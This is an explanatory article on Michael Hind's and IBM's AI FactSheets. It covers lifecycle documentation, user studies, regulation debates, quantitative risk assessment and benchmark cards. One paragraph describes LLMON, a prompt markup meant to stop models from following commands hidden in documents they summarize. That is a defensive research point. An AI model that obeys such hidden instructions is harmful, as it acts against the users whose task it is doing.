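# Michael Hind on AI documentation as a tool of governance and regulation

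## Who is Michael Hind, and what are AI FactSheets?

Michael Hind is a computer scientist at IBM Research who works on AI governance and transparency and helped create AI FactSheets. A FactSheet is a structured collection of facts about how an AI model or service is developed, tested, deployed and used. AI governance means the rules, roles and checks that companies and public authorities use to control AI systems and decide who is accountable for them. Documentation matters to governance because an outsider, or even a colleague in another department, usually cannot tell from a finished model what data went into it or how it performed in testing.

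In 2018 the field had no agreed form for such records. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) noted that there was no standard way to report how well a trained model performs, even when the model affects people's health care or employment. Hind and his IBM colleagues posted their own proposal that August. In later papers they argued that documentation supports accountability, audits and compliance with the law.

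Hind came to this subject from programming languages. He received his doctorate from New York University in 1991 and taught computer science at the State University of New York at New Paltz. His work on Jikes RVM, a research system for running Java programs, earned a SIGPLAN Software Award in 2012. By 2019, according to O'Reilly's conference biography *Michael Hind*, he had led departments of dozens of researchers in software engineering, cloud computing and related fields, and had moved on to what the industry calls trusted AI. IBM's profile, *Michael Hind*, lists him as a Distinguished Research Staff Member. It includes AI FactSheets among the commercial offerings that he and his colleagues launched, alongside the open-source projects AI Fairness 360 and AI Explainability 360.

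Hind was still at IBM Research in March 2026, when he, Ahmed and colleagues proposed a markup language for large language models in *LLMON* (2026). The markup labels the parts of a prompt, for example as instruction or data, so that a model is less likely to follow a command hidden in a document it was only asked to summarize. *LLMON* compares these labels to types in programming languages, Hind's old field.

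It is hard to say how much of the FactSheets idea is Hind's own. He was listed first on the August 2018 version. The journal version, *FactSheets*, by Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), lists its fourteen authors alphabetically, so Matthew Arnold comes first only because of his surname. Aleksandra Mojsilović, then head of AI foundations at IBM Research, presented the proposal to the public in a blog post, which VentureBeat reported on. Hind was the third of five authors on the group's main practical guide, *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, by Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020). Two years later, an author note to a summary of *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, by Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022), described him as leading the FactSheets project.

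That makes him a central figure in a joint effort, and he shares the arguments in these papers with his co-authors. The few texts in which he speaks alone are short. One is the synopsis of a talk for the National Cryptologic Foundation, which says the talk will cover some IBM approaches to finding and addressing the "significant risks" of AI systems but doesn't elaborate on how documentation might help.

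### The AI lifecycle

A FactSheet covers the whole AI lifecycle, from stating a system's purpose to data, training, validation, deployment and monitoring. Richards and colleagues describe the lifecycle through four roles. The business owner asks for a model, states its purpose and decides how to measure its success. The owner can also set limits in the request, such as a threshold for bias or a required level of explainability. A data scientist then selects and prepares data, tries and tunes algorithms, and produces a candidate model.

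Before deployment, a model validator who is independent of the developers often tests the candidate against the measures the business owner chose, perhaps on different data. If the validator approves, an AI operations engineer deploys the model and monitors its performance. If the results fall short, the engineer has to act and inform the others.

At a bank that wants a model to score credit applications, the business owner might run the lending division, the data scientist might sit in a technical team, and the validator might belong to the risk management department. No one person knows everything about the model. The data scientist knows why certain records were dropped from the training data, for example, while the operations engineer knows how the model behaved in its sixth month of use. Work can also return to an earlier phase, as when an engineer sends a poorly performing model back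 to the data scientist. Richards and colleagues conclude that a FactSheet must include facts from every phase and from several people, ideally recorded as they do the work.

### What a FactSheet contains

Arnold and colleagues drew up a long list of questions for the supplier of an AI service to answer, in five categories:

- Purpose: what the service does, who should use it and for what. The supplier also states whether the output passes a human being before anyone acts on it or feeds straight into another system.
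- Performance: the test data, the method of testing, the choice of metrics and the results, along with any way for a third party to verify them. The authors want figures broken down by group where that matters to the customer, for instance by age, gender or region.
- Safety: a wider category than the everyday word suggests. It takes in fairness, explainability, the consent of the people whose data the service uses, and redress for anyone it harms. It also covers dataset shift, a growing mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, which can make the model less accurate.
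- Security: how someone could attack or abuse the service, how the supplier protects users' data, and whether anyone has tested the service against inputs designed to fool it.
- Lineage: the record of which data, model versions, settings and test results lie behind a deployed system. With a good one, an auditor could establish exactly which version was running on a given past date and how often the supplier had retrained it.

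The authors call the list a starting point and let suppliers skip questions that do not apply. They also accept "Proprietary" as an answer to the questions about purpose. In their example, a company that sells fraud detection for health insurance claims does not want to reveal its algorithm, but they say it should still name the class of algorithm and supply sample outputs with explanations. A supplier can therefore fill in a FactSheet properly and still leave out something a regulator would want to know.

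The first worked examples described two fictitious services, one for verifying fingerprints and one for finding trending topics on social media. By June 2020 Richards and colleagues had produced FactSheets for nearly two dozen models, including ones for translation, object detection, weather forecasting and crop yields. That experience changed the idea of what a FactSheet should be. In the 2019 paper, Hind and his co-authors had hoped to identify a common set of properties, although they already doubted that one complete list could suit every industry. The methodology paper states outright that "one size does not fit all".

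Its answer is the FactSheet template, the set of questions that a FactSheet answers for a particular audience and purpose. A validator may need details of data cleaning and bias metrics. A business owner may care only whether the deployed model does its job, while a regulator may want a report on compliance with established practice. One model can therefore have several FactSheets. The intended readers also changed. Arnold and colleagues wrote mainly about customers choosing among services on the market, whereas most of the readers Richards and colleagues describe work inside the organization that builds the model. An internal record can be more detailed and candid than a public label, but the public may never see it.

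### Why document the whole service?

Other researchers were proposing documents for the parts of an AI system at about the same time. The datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced in 2018, describes a dataset's origin, main characteristics, possible biases and suggested uses. A model card reports how a single trained model performed under various conditions and what its makers intend it for.

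Arnold and colleagues chose instead to document the finished service, and they give three reasons. Developers who buy an AI service never handle its models or datasets directly. They send it requests through a programming interface and use the output. A speech-to-speech translation service may combine separate models for recognizing, translating and synthesizing speech, each with its own training data, and a customer with all three model cards would still lack a description of the whole product.

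Another reason is the difference in expertise between builders and buyers. The people who build these services are mostly data scientists, while the people who buy them tend to be software developers, who may not know what to ask. The wider that gap, the authors argue, the more a customer needs the service's important attributes set out in a standard form, as on a food label.

Their remaining reason, safety, is the strongest of the three. A system made of safe components can be unsafe, and engineers can sometimes build a safe system out of unsafe ones, so testing each part does not show how the whole behaves. Some properties, such as resistance to adversarial attack, do not apply to a dataset on its own.

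Datasheets and model cards are still useful alongside FactSheets. The FactSheet questions include a request for suppliers to attach datasheets for their test data, and a company that builds a service from other firms' models would ideally include those firms' FactSheets in its own. Richards and colleagues also use the name FactSheet for records of single models, which blurs the distinction between FactSheets and model cards.

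### The supplier's declaration of conformity

The IBM group modeled FactSheets on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document from product safety in which a supplier gives written assurance that its product meets stated requirements. Makers of telecommunications and transport equipment use such declarations, often when no law requires them to. In August 2018 the group still called its own documents supplier's declarations of conformity, with "factsheet" as the everyday name.

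In a declaration, the supplier tests the product and vouches for the result, whereas third-party certification requires an independent body to confirm that the product meets the requirements. Arnold and colleagues describe declarations as often voluntary and certifications as mandatory, but their own survey of other industries includes a compulsory declaration. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires manufacturers and importers to declare that their goods comply with its safety rules, and in many cases it accepts the supplier's own testing. For children's products, it requires tests by a laboratory that it has accepted. Arnold and colleagues proposed that FactSheets begin as voluntary declarations and thought certification might follow for the applications with the highest stakes.

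The analogy has a weakness, which the authors partly acknowledge. A declaration of conformity states that a product conforms to something, usually a published standard, but in 2019 no such standard existed for most of what a FactSheet covers. The authors report that nobody had standardized even which error measure to use or how to estimate it, and they knew of no standard test for a model's sensitivity to dataset shift. Early FactSheets therefore had to describe what the supplier had done and leave readers to judge whether it was enough. The authors expected suppliers to cite standard test protocols once they existed.

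### IBM's products and patent

IBM had an early commercial interest in the idea. Nearly everyone who wrote the 2019 paper worked for the company, and the paper appeared in IBM's own research journal. On 1 November 2019 IBM applied for a US patent on software that produces such documentation automatically, and the patent office granted it on 1 March 2022. The patent, *Generation and management of an artificial intelligence (AI) model documentation*, by Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2022), names Hind among its fifteen inventors. It presents manual documentation as costly and inconsistent work that can take months. In the patented method, a policy sets which facts to collect about a model, and a template sets which of them appear in the FactSheet and in what order. Some of the claims also specify that information can be added to a FactSheet but not removed, and that any change to the model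 triggers a new version.

On 9 December 2020, Dobrin (2020) announced on IBM's behalf that the company would build automated FactSheets into Watson Studio, part of its Cloud Pak for Data platform, during 2021. He cited an IBM-commissioned survey in which 68% of AI professionals at larger companies said their teams spent a medium or large amount of time documenting data and models for compliance and reporting. This is some evidence of demand, though the figure reflects impressions of time spent, not whether the documents were useful. Dobrin illustrated the benefits with a hypothetical telecommunications company.

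IBM has often compared FactSheets to the nutrition labels on food, but the product suited more specialized readers. BigDATAwire's *A Nutrition Label for AI* (2021) reported that the product's PDF reports were for knowledgeable people such as data scientists and regulators. By January 2022, IBM was promoting the tool, now spelled AI Factsheets, to validators and approvers and for compliance audits (IBM, 2022). It could also gather information about models built on Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms. IBM stands to gain if companies or regulators demand such records, which is a good reason to look for independent evidence about their value.

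The product began inside a data catalogue, Watson Knowledge Catalog, and later became a separate service, according to IBM's *AI Factsheets for Cloud Pak for Data*. IBM stopped supporting it as a stand-alone tool from version 5.3.0. On the product page current in August 2026, *AI Factsheets*, IBM tells the remaining stand-alone customers to move to watsonx.governance, its broader package for managing AI risk and compliance. Within that package, FactSheets still serve the purpose the researchers intended. The software uses them to log facts about models automatically, according to IBM's *Governing AI models in watsonx.governance*, and the package covers generative AI as well as older kinds of machine learning. Development of the component seems to have slowed. In the 2026 release notes for its Software Hub, IBM lists new features for many other services but only fixes for AI Factsheets 5.4.0.

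## How would lifecycle documentation help auditors and regulators, and has it worked?

Suppose a bank used a model to reject a loan application in March, and in November a regulator asks whether the bank treated the applicant fairly. By then the bank may have retrained the model several times, and the data scientist who prepared the training data may have left. An auditor needs to know which version was running in March, what data it was trained on and how it performed in tests, and can't learn this by examining the November version.

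Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to make such questions answerable. They argue that regulators, users and the people an AI service affects must be able to audit the systems behind it, and that some of them may need to reproduce its past outputs. People and software would record facts as they work. Each change to the service would start a new version of the FactSheet, and staff could add test results but not remove them. These rules also appear in IBM's patent.

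This produces a fixed record for each version of the service. The auditor finds the version that was running on the day of the loan decision, then looks up its training data, settings and test results. The other records show how accuracy and safety measures changed over time and what prompted each retraining. The bank can also use the records before anyone complains, to compare the model's performance in use with its performance in development.

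The ban on removing results matters most when a result is embarrassing. If a validator found in February that the model approved too few loans for one group, the bank couldn't delete the finding after a complaint. But the ban covers only results that somebody entered, so a team could hide an unflattering test by running it outside the system and never logging it. False entries would also be permanent. Arnold and colleagues imagine suppliers automatically posting FactSheets to a blockchain or similar shared ledger. That would make the record harder to alter, but it wouldn't make the original entries more accurate.

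Records can also be missing when the bank's service includes another firm's model. The authors expect customers to press for these records, much as retailers make demands of their suppliers.

### What happened when developers wrote FactSheets

The scheme depends on people recording the right facts. Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019), in *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, studied how well developers did this. They interviewed six data scientists, half of them from outside their own research and development organization, about how they might use FactSheets. Separately, nine IBM developers each wrote a FactSheet for a model or service of their own, with a 39-question sample as a guide. They were asked to write for an imagined reader choosing among models in an online marketplace. Six of the nine later answered a list of ten questions in a one-hour session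 with one of the researchers.

Some developers had forgotten important details, such as how they had transformed their training data. In one case the dataset had only 25 columns and 1,000 rows, and the data scientist who had cut it to 12 columns was still available. Reconstructing the changes still took several hours over two days, until the data scientist found the file containing the code. This is a single anecdote, but an auditor asking about a large dataset a year later would probably have more trouble, which is a good argument for recording facts as the work happens.

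Better timing won't fix the problem with the developers' answers about bias. Most developers assumed that bias was not an issue for their model and marked the question as not applicable, even where further questions from the researchers showed that it could be an issue. The researchers add that a developer who knows the standard bias measures may still note only that the data contains no protected characteristic, such as race, without looking for other columns that correlate with it. For a regulator this is worse than a forgotten detail, because a form with "not applicable" in the bias field looks complete.

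Developers also found it hard to know what their readers would need, and those who knew a model well left out details a newcomer would want. There were two exceptions. A known group of managers reviewed a set of salary and staff retention models every year, and in financial services, separate teams write documents of around 100 pages for known regulators with known criteria. This suggests that a regulator that states in advance what it will check may improve documentation as much as any template does. Elsewhere, the uncertainty seems to have lasted. *A comprehensive review of techniques for documenting artificial intelligence* (Königstorfer, 2024) still described practitioners as unsure how to document AI.

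All nine developers and five of the six interviewees thought FactSheets were valuable. But a large part of the appeal was the belief that software could collect much of the information, and the developers who tried the ten-question form found it difficult and time-consuming. The study shows that these problems occur, but it had too few participants to show how common they are, and none of the developers was writing for an auditor.

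### A shared repository for facts

Hind and colleagues concluded that facts had to be easy to record as they arose. They proposed a shared FactSheet repository with an open programming interface, because they thought a single system containing every tool a company's staff use would constrain people's work too much. Any tool could use the interface to register a model, post facts about it or retrieve them later. For example, a test program could send its results automatically, while a manager typed in a sentence about the model's intended use.

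As in IBM's patent, a policy would govern which facts the company collects, and templates would arrange them for each kind of reader. The company could also use tags and access rights to hide proprietary details from readers without permission. A regulator might see the results of required tests and privacy checks but not the model's internal structure. This is convenient for both sides, but the company sets the permissions, so a regulator with no independent right of access would see only what the company chose to show.

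IBM went on to build much of this. In 2022 it was offering a Python software kit that sent details of models to a central catalogue and connected to monitoring of their quality, fairness and drift. In its current product documentation, IBM describes software that starts a FactSheet when a company begins tracking a model, or a prompt template for a generative model, and adds facts as the model or template moves through the lifecycle.

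Two IBM examples in the OECD's *Use cases using the IBM Factsheets* (2023) suggest that automation might save work. The FactSheet for a model that classifies audio clips drew on interviews with the data scientists and several rounds of comments from experts and possible users, and took about a week's effort in all. For a model that predicts mortgage approvals, software recorded the data scientist's changes to the data and the tests performed, but people still had to supply the model's purpose and decide which tests it needed. The OECD page doesn't give the time spent on the mortgage FactSheet, so the saving is a plausible guess.

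Software is good at recording version numbers, settings and standard accuracy scores, but Hind and colleagues accept that only knowledgeable people can answer questions such as what a model is for, how someone might misuse it or whether staff will rely on it too heavily. In slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Hind gave this advice on evaluation: "Don't measure what is easy, measure what matters". The same slides list automatic collection as one of the main elements of FactSheets. That is slightly in tension with his advice, since the facts that are easiest to collect automatically may not be the ones a regulator most needs.

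### The seven-step method

In 2020 Richards and colleagues turned to the question that had troubled the developers, which was what to write and for whom. They propose that a company appoint a small FactSheets team to carry out seven steps:

1. Ask the intended readers what decisions they make and what they need to know.
2. Ask the people who build and run the model what facts they can supply.
3. Draft a FactSheet template.
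4. Fill it in as a trial, to find obvious gaps.
5. Have the people who actually know the facts complete it.
6. Have readers judge the result against their own work, separately for each role.
7. Repeat the process for other readers and purposes.

The authors suggest starting with one person in each role and half an hour of conversation. Their example of a reader is a model validator, whom the team would ask how much data science she knows and whether she is aware of the regulatory issues. External regulators and review boards come up mainly at step seven, as readers a company might write for once its internal FactSheets are working. A company that stops after step six may have excellent internal records but nothing suitable for a regulator.

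The method assumes that different AI systems need different documentation. Hind and his co-authors report that a FactSheet in a regulated industry may run to a hundred pages or more, while a startup selling a simple component may need little more than a statement of purpose, inputs and outputs. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), a small study at Geneva University Hospitals, provides some outside evidence that needs vary with the stakes, though it did not test FactSheets. Participants wanted more transparency as the AI's role grew from informing a patient to diagnosis and treatment.

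Tailoring makes FactSheets harder to compare, a problem for regulators that the 2020 paper doesn't really address. Many participants in the 2019 study wanted to compare FactSheets. A regulator overseeing fifty banks would too, but couldn't easily do so if every bank designed its own template. Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues do expect some standards to emerge. In the version published in 2021, *A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, they also limit their claim about tailoring to documents more detailed than a short, nutrition-style label. A common summary with specialized sections beneath it would fit that position and give regulators something to compare.

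The 2021 version also recommends involving people outside the company whom the model affects, such as loan applicants or patients. The authors think people who have experienced marginalization are better placed to spot some harms. Involving them would help with the bias question that developers had dismissed, but it would also add work.

### One object detector, two FactSheets

Richards and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that finds objects in photographs and labels them as one of 80 kinds, such as a person, car or bicycle. IBM offered the model in an open catalogue. The FactSheet was meant for software developers deciding whether to build the model into a product. Its template had ten questions on topics such as the model's purpose, training data, performance and weaknesses.

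The completed FactSheet openly reports the model's weaknesses. In tests on 100 images, even the mildest random noise or blur cut the stability of the model's output to about half. Small changes designed to fool the model also worked well. The FactSheet states that the model performs poorly on badly lit or low-resolution pictures, and that nobody had evaluated how it would perform if the kind of images it received changed. On bias, it cites an outside study of gender in the training data and warns that nobody had fully evaluated other kinds.

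In the paper's hypothetical example, a developer then uses the model in a service for a city. Residents photograph graffiti, broken glass or an open fire hydrant, and the service identifies the problem and sends a repair crew to the phone's location. The city's AI ethics board must decide whether the service is appropriate. The board has little use for the model's architecture, so its template includes only a question about the general class of model. It needs much more information about personal data, since the city could probably trace a photo to the phone's owner. In the European Union, the board would also need to know how the service complies with data protection law.

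The same weakness can matter more to one reader than to another. Poor performance in bad light is a practical limitation for the developer, who can choose another model. For the city it is close to the central issue, because untrained residents will take the pictures at odd angles and in all conditions. Another worry is that the model might miss damage on crowded streets, so that wealthier, less crowded areas get more repairs. The board's template includes a request to describe possible bias even if the training data contains no protected characteristics, so developers can't simply cite their absence as an answer.

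The oversight half of the example is hypothetical, however. IBM's team completed the developer's FactSheet, but for the ethics board it published only part of a template, with eight questions and no answers. There was no real board to interview at step one or to judge a finished document at step six. The example makes a sensible case for separate templates, but it doesn't show that an ethics board would find its own template useful.

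### The trial in healthcare

The most substantial test of the method was *A Field Study of a Human-Centered Process for Increasing AI Transparency* (Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, 2022), which followed teams at one organization as they documented four healthcare models over three months. One model helped investigators of fraud in Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes, find relevant policy passages. Another predicted the risk of death during a hospital stay. The third concerned surgical complications, and the fourth identified groups whose health might improve if their social circumstances did.

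The researchers held 17 interviews with 16 people. Six had created the FactSheets and ten were readers. One creator gave two interviews, about different models. The teams finished FactSheets only for the fraud and mortality models, so each of the ten readers assessed one of those two.

None of the teams had training in this kind of user research, but they managed to follow the steps. One data scientist tried to save time by skipping the conversations with readers, and his team then had to rewrite much of the document. In all seven interviews, FactSheet creators said the method improved consistency, and in five they said it had revealed something new that they needed to document. They gave a clear yes in only three interviews when asked whether it had improved their documentation practices.

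Each creator spent about 6 to 24 hours on a model. In their summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Piorkowski and colleagues give this range as the time needed for a single FactSheet, which understates the total where several people contributed. The two creators interviewed about the fraud model spent 39 hours between them, and the three interviewed about the mortality model spent 33. Neither total includes the readers' time. Richards and colleagues also report a maximum of 24 hours, roughly half of it spent on readers' feedback, from early use by three IBM teams, but both figures may include some of the same people.

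Readers rated the FactSheets on a seven-point scale for completeness, supporting evidence, vocabulary, understandability, layout, presentation and organization. Scores were high on all seven criteria, and Piorkowski and colleagues call the overall quality "excellent". Nine of the ten readers preferred the FactSheets to their previous documentation. The tenth already knew the existing material on the mortality model and saw no added benefit. Readers particularly liked having one place to look, with links to further detail and the names of people to contact.

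Yet seven of the ten also named something missing. The longest list came from the regulatory specialist, who wanted nine additions, among them:

- the model's known risks
- the steps the team had taken to reduce those risks
- a summary of the model's evaluation
- guidance on interpreting its performance measures
- the costs and benefits of deploying it

These are central to an auditor's work. The published part of the fraud model's template has fields for bias, conditions in which the model performs poorly, and when to stop using it, but none for known risks or mitigations. The same specialist expected the FactSheet to save time by replacing three preparatory meetings of five or six people. So the document looked useful as a starting point for a compliance review but left out much of what the review would cover.

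The paper suggests that the teams may have gone through too few rounds of feedback, about two on average, or kept the FactSheets short on purpose. It also raises the possibility that the researchers' questions prompted readers to notice gaps. If so, an ordinary reader might not notice that the risks were missing, which would be a greater concern in an audit than a low rating.

The study first appeared in January 2022 as *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* and got its present title in a March 2024 revision. The revision reports the same participants, working hours, answers and lists of missing items, so it adds no new evidence, but it states the study's limits more clearly. The participants worked for the same company as the researchers, though in a different organization, and the interviews relied on the participants' memories. The researchers also say that they concentrated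 on internal uses of documentation, while accepting that auditors and regulators need documents tailored to them.

All three authors had helped create the method they were evaluating, and two had also worked with Piorkowski, González and colleagues (2020) on the rating scale. That doesn't make the results wrong, and they reported the missing items in detail, which counts in their favor. But the opinions of ten colleagues on two documents are weak evidence of what an outside auditor could do with them.

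Neither this study nor the 2019 one measured whether audits became faster or more accurate, or whether anyone suffered less harm. A fairly simple direct test would give some auditors a FactSheet and others the usual scattered records for the same model, then compare how many known problems each group finds.

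## Should AI documentation be voluntary, required by law or checked by outsiders?

The studies of FactSheets took place mostly inside IBM, where a researcher could ask a developer to write one. A supplier selling to outside customers needs another reason to write a FactSheet, and those customers need a reason to believe it.

### The case for starting voluntarily

Arnold and colleagues argued that FactSheets should be voluntary at first because suppliers and customers needed time to agree on what they should contain, and suppliers needed room to innovate. They accepted that writing a FactSheet would be an extra burden, but expected customers to reward the suppliers who took it on. Peer pressure might then make FactSheets a requirement in practice, like the Energy Star labels that show how efficient an appliance is.

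This relies on the "market for lemons", an idea from economics that George Akerlof described in 1970. Suppose good used cars are worth $10,000, bad ones ("lemons") are worth $4,000, and buyers can't tell them apart. If half the cars are lemons, a buyer will offer about $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so they leave the market, the share of lemons rises, and buyers offer even less. Arnold and colleagues thought businesses buying AI services were in a similar position, because many lack the expertise to judge them. The supplier of a good service could use a FactSheet to show its quality and win customers.

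The argument works only if bad suppliers can't write equally impressive FactSheets. Hind and his co-authors saw this problem and wrote that suppliers shouldn't choose their own metrics and test conditions, since they might pick flattering ones. They proposed that standards define each metric precisely enough for customers to reproduce the results, which might make "onerous" third-party testing unnecessary. But customers who can't judge a service will probably also struggle to rerun its tests.

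The market also rewards suppliers for satisfying buyers, who aren't always the people at risk. A bank that buys a credit model wants to know whether it predicts defaults. An applicant whom the model wrongly rejects isn't the supplier's customer and can't put pressure on the supplier by switching to a competitor.

Arnold and colleagues would probably limit any later certification to the highest-stakes applications, regulated business uses and the public sector. This seems to be because, in their survey of other industries, they expected compulsory outside checks in mature ones, where people are confident that meeting the requirements makes a product safer. They warned that imposing such checks while the requirements are still new could stifle an industry for no good reason. For example, a company could pay for a certificate that proves little because the fairness test behind it was badly chosen.

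The same survey includes a middle course. A US company that wants to issue stock must file a detailed account of its finances and risks with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which comments on the documents and expects corrections, but nobody has to rate the stock. The authors don't propose this approach for AI, though it would let a regulator challenge a weak FactSheet without setting up a certification scheme.

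They also cite an objection from Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official, that industry's participation is welcome but should not stand in the way of legislation. They give the objection one sentence and don't answer it, but it deserves more attention because a voluntary period has no natural end. AI keeps changing, so suppliers can always argue that the contents of a FactSheet are not settled yet.

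### The CLeAR framework

By 2024 several governments had drafted or passed rules that called for documentation. *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman et al., 2024) mentions the EU AI Act, a G7 code of conduct and a congressional hearing in May 2023 that included calls for "fact sheets" or "nutrition labels" for AI. Hind wrote the paper with twelve others, including researchers from Microsoft, Hugging Face and several universities. They write that documentation "should be mandatory" when people create, use or sell datasets, models and AI systems, and call it "necessary but not sufficient for accountability".

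This is compatible with the earlier position, since Arnold and colleagues proposed voluntary FactSheets only as a first stage. Each text also presents its authors' shared position, so the difference between them is not evidence that Hind changed his mind.

The framework's name comes from four principles. Documentation should be:

- Comparable: it follows a well-defined format, so that readers can set one document beside another. The authors think every dataset, model and system should come with certain basic facts, such as its intended use.
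- Legible: its intended readers can understand it. It should also be open about gaps in knowledge and areas that need improvement.
- Actionable: it has the right level of detail for the decision its reader has to make.
- Robust: somebody keeps it up to date, and the organization gives them the time and support to do so.

These principles can conflict. For FactSheets, the most important conflict is between making documents comparable and customizing them. A model that detects cancer in medical images should report its sensitivity, the share of real cancers it finds, because missing one is so harmful. For a spam filter, overall accuracy may be the better measure. A single form for both would include some pointless questions or leave out important ones.

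An appendix to the framework, in the PDF published by Harvard's Shorenstein Center, gives IBM's FactSheets as its example of customized documents that are hard to compare. Its opposite example is the Dataset Nutrition Label, whose standard questions aren't all relevant to every dataset. The framework's first two authors work on those labels, so they and Hind were admitting weaknesses in their own formats.

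For a regulator, being able to compare documents should probably come first. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) recommend standard documents by default, with deliberate exceptions. For example, a company might use one template for all its models but drop the section on data labeling for those that learn without labels.

The Shorenstein Center's *Summary of the CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (2024) gives the clearest advice to policymakers. It recommends that rules cover the whole lifecycle, starting when someone first has the idea for a system. Policymakers can influence companies by requiring them to disclose documents at certain times and to certain audiences, but the summary cautions that such requirements will probably fail unless organizations provide the skills, time and executive support. The full version ends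 with the hope that it will inform "area-specific" regulation, which suggests separate rules for fields such as health or lending.

Chmielinski and colleagues also consider what should happen when documents are missing or misleading, or reveal a problem with the system. The operator could hand decisions back to people or take the system offline until someone fixes the problem, but the researchers don't settle who would order either step. They also allow the review to be internal or external, so a company could meet such a documentation requirement without any outsider checking whether the document was true.

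### Testing the model as well as its records

In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022, revised 2024), Piorkowski, Hind and Richards consider what an assessor could measure directly. They observe that most proposed AI rules specify which processes companies must follow and record. Rules in older industries also include numbers, such as the US limit on how much electricity a refrigerator of a given capacity may use in a year. They suggest that AI rules could eventually include both. New York City had already partly done this with a law on hiring software, which requires independent auditors to measure bias and the results to be published, but sets no passing score.

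Measurement is especially useful when there are no records. A company may get a model from a vendor, or by acquiring another firm, and receive no information about how it was built. Reconstructing that information may be too expensive or impossible. An assessor can still examine the model, much as a home inspector examines a house without knowing how the builders worked. At a minimum, the assessor must be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs, though access to the training data allows more thorough tests.

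Piorkowski and colleagues list five kinds of risk that existing methods can at least partly measure:

- Performance and uncertainty: how accurate the model is, whether its accuracy varies between parts of the data, and how certain its predictions are.
- Fairness: how likely the model is to treat one group worse than another when the groups don't differ in any way that matters for the task.
- Privacy: how easily someone with access to the model could infer personal information about the people in its training data.
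- Adversarial robustness: how easily an attacker could change the output by subtly altering the input, or steal the model by studying its answers.
- Explainability: how well people can find out why the model made a particular decision. The authors say this one still needs better measures.

Such tests could catch a supplier whose FactSheet overstates a model's accuracy, but they couldn't show whether people had agreed to the use of their data or why the developers left out certain records. The authors therefore present testing as an addition to good documentation, and still consider governing the whole lifecycle the best way to reduce risk.

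They are cautious about requiring AI systems to meet fixed scores, though regulators and companies might both like a rule to "measure these metrics and ensure their values fall within these ranges". Fairness alone has more than 70 metrics, which reflect different ideas of what is fair and can give conflicting results. Acceptable values also depend on the use. For example, a business might tolerate a less accurate fraud detector if fraud costs it little, while customers have limited patience with a bad chatbot.

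A single overall score is riskier still, because it can hide the result that matters most. A credit model that scores well on privacy and robustness but badly on fairness might still have a respectable average. People also tend to repeat a score without its caveats, as journalists do when they report that one candidate is "beating" another by less than a poll's margin of error. And nobody yet knows how to make overall scores comparable when models do different jobs and so are assessed with different metrics.

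Hind is similarly cautious in his slides for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He calls evaluation "an abstraction of efficacy" and describes testing a machine learning model as "testing corner cases w/o knowing the corners", meaning that testers don't know in advance which unusual situations will cause trouble. He also reports large variation among the enterprises he has dealt with, which would make a single threshold hard to set. He doesn't say in the slides whether the law should require documentation.

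Piorkowski and colleagues describe a trade-off between internal and external assessment. Internal assessment is cheaper, but the assessors may have a conflict of interest. External assessment is more objective, but it could leak proprietary information. Their example from US banking combines the two. Independent validators inside the bank assess each model, their work feeds into periodic outside audits, and banks that don't comply face serious consequences. This combination seems a better guide for high-stakes AI than a choice between self-declaration and full certification, because the validators can examine each model closely and the outside audits give them a reason to be honest.

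### Benchmarks and a catalogue of risks

A test result is only useful to readers who know what the test measured. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024), which Hind co-wrote, extends documentation to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare large language models. Its template covers a benchmark's purpose, data and methods, how to interpret its scores, the risks it addresses and the uses it isn't suited to.

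One of their examples is BBQ, a benchmark for measuring social bias in a model's answers to questions. According to its card, BBQ covers only certain kinds of bias and focuses on US English. A supplier could truthfully report a good BBQ score for a customer service system in India, and a reader without the card might not realize how little the score showed.

Sokol and colleagues also matched more than 130 benchmarks to existing lists of AI risks. Many tested for bias, but few addressed risks such as the effect on jobs. A law requiring companies to report benchmark results would therefore miss some important risks, because they would have no suitable test.

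The researchers interviewed potential users of benchmarks about their needs and showed them sample cards. They also asked the creators of existing benchmarks to check cards that software had drafted from their papers. Both groups responded well, which is evidence that people like the format and find it clear, but not that it helps them choose better benchmarks.

The cards use the vocabulary of IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue that groups risks by where they arise, such as in a model's inputs or outputs. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), by Bagehorn and colleagues, describes the catalogue and a set of open-source tools for connecting it to other lists of risks and building questionnaires. A shared list could help with developers who marked bias as "not applicable", because they would be responding to specific risks instead of a general question.

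In an outside assessment, *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) ranks the catalogue among the most practically serious published frameworks. It also notes a drawback for compliance: regulators group risks by the kind of harm, so companies have to translate between the two systems. Eticas has some interest in praising the catalogue, because IBM's tools include the Eticas taxonomy.

Other IBM researchers have since automated the writing of benchmark cards. In *Auto-BenchmarkCard*, Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025) use a language model to draft a card, split the draft into small factual statements and score each one against the source documents. They acknowledge that a card can pass this check and still mislead by leaving something out. For example, if a benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish with a few questions in Portuguese, a card that lists only Portuguese would pass. An auditor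 who verified every sentence in a FactSheet could miss the same kind of omission.

### Selective reporting and fear of liability

Many outside readers also worry most about what companies leave out. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 legal and civil society experts and asked each to examine a completed document, such as a Google model card or a Microsoft transparency note. Participants feared that companies would publish documents for their safest and best-developed models but not for the ones that most needed scrutiny. One attorney said the published documents might distract researchers from the hidden problems. Another participant thought companies used such documents to "head off stronger regulation", much as Nemitz had feared.

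These are opinions, mostly from people in the United States, and FactSheets weren't among the documents offered. The researchers worked for Microsoft at the time, and some people they approached refused to join research funded by a technology company. The researchers therefore suspect their participants were more favorable to industry efforts than the field as a whole, which makes their criticism more striking.

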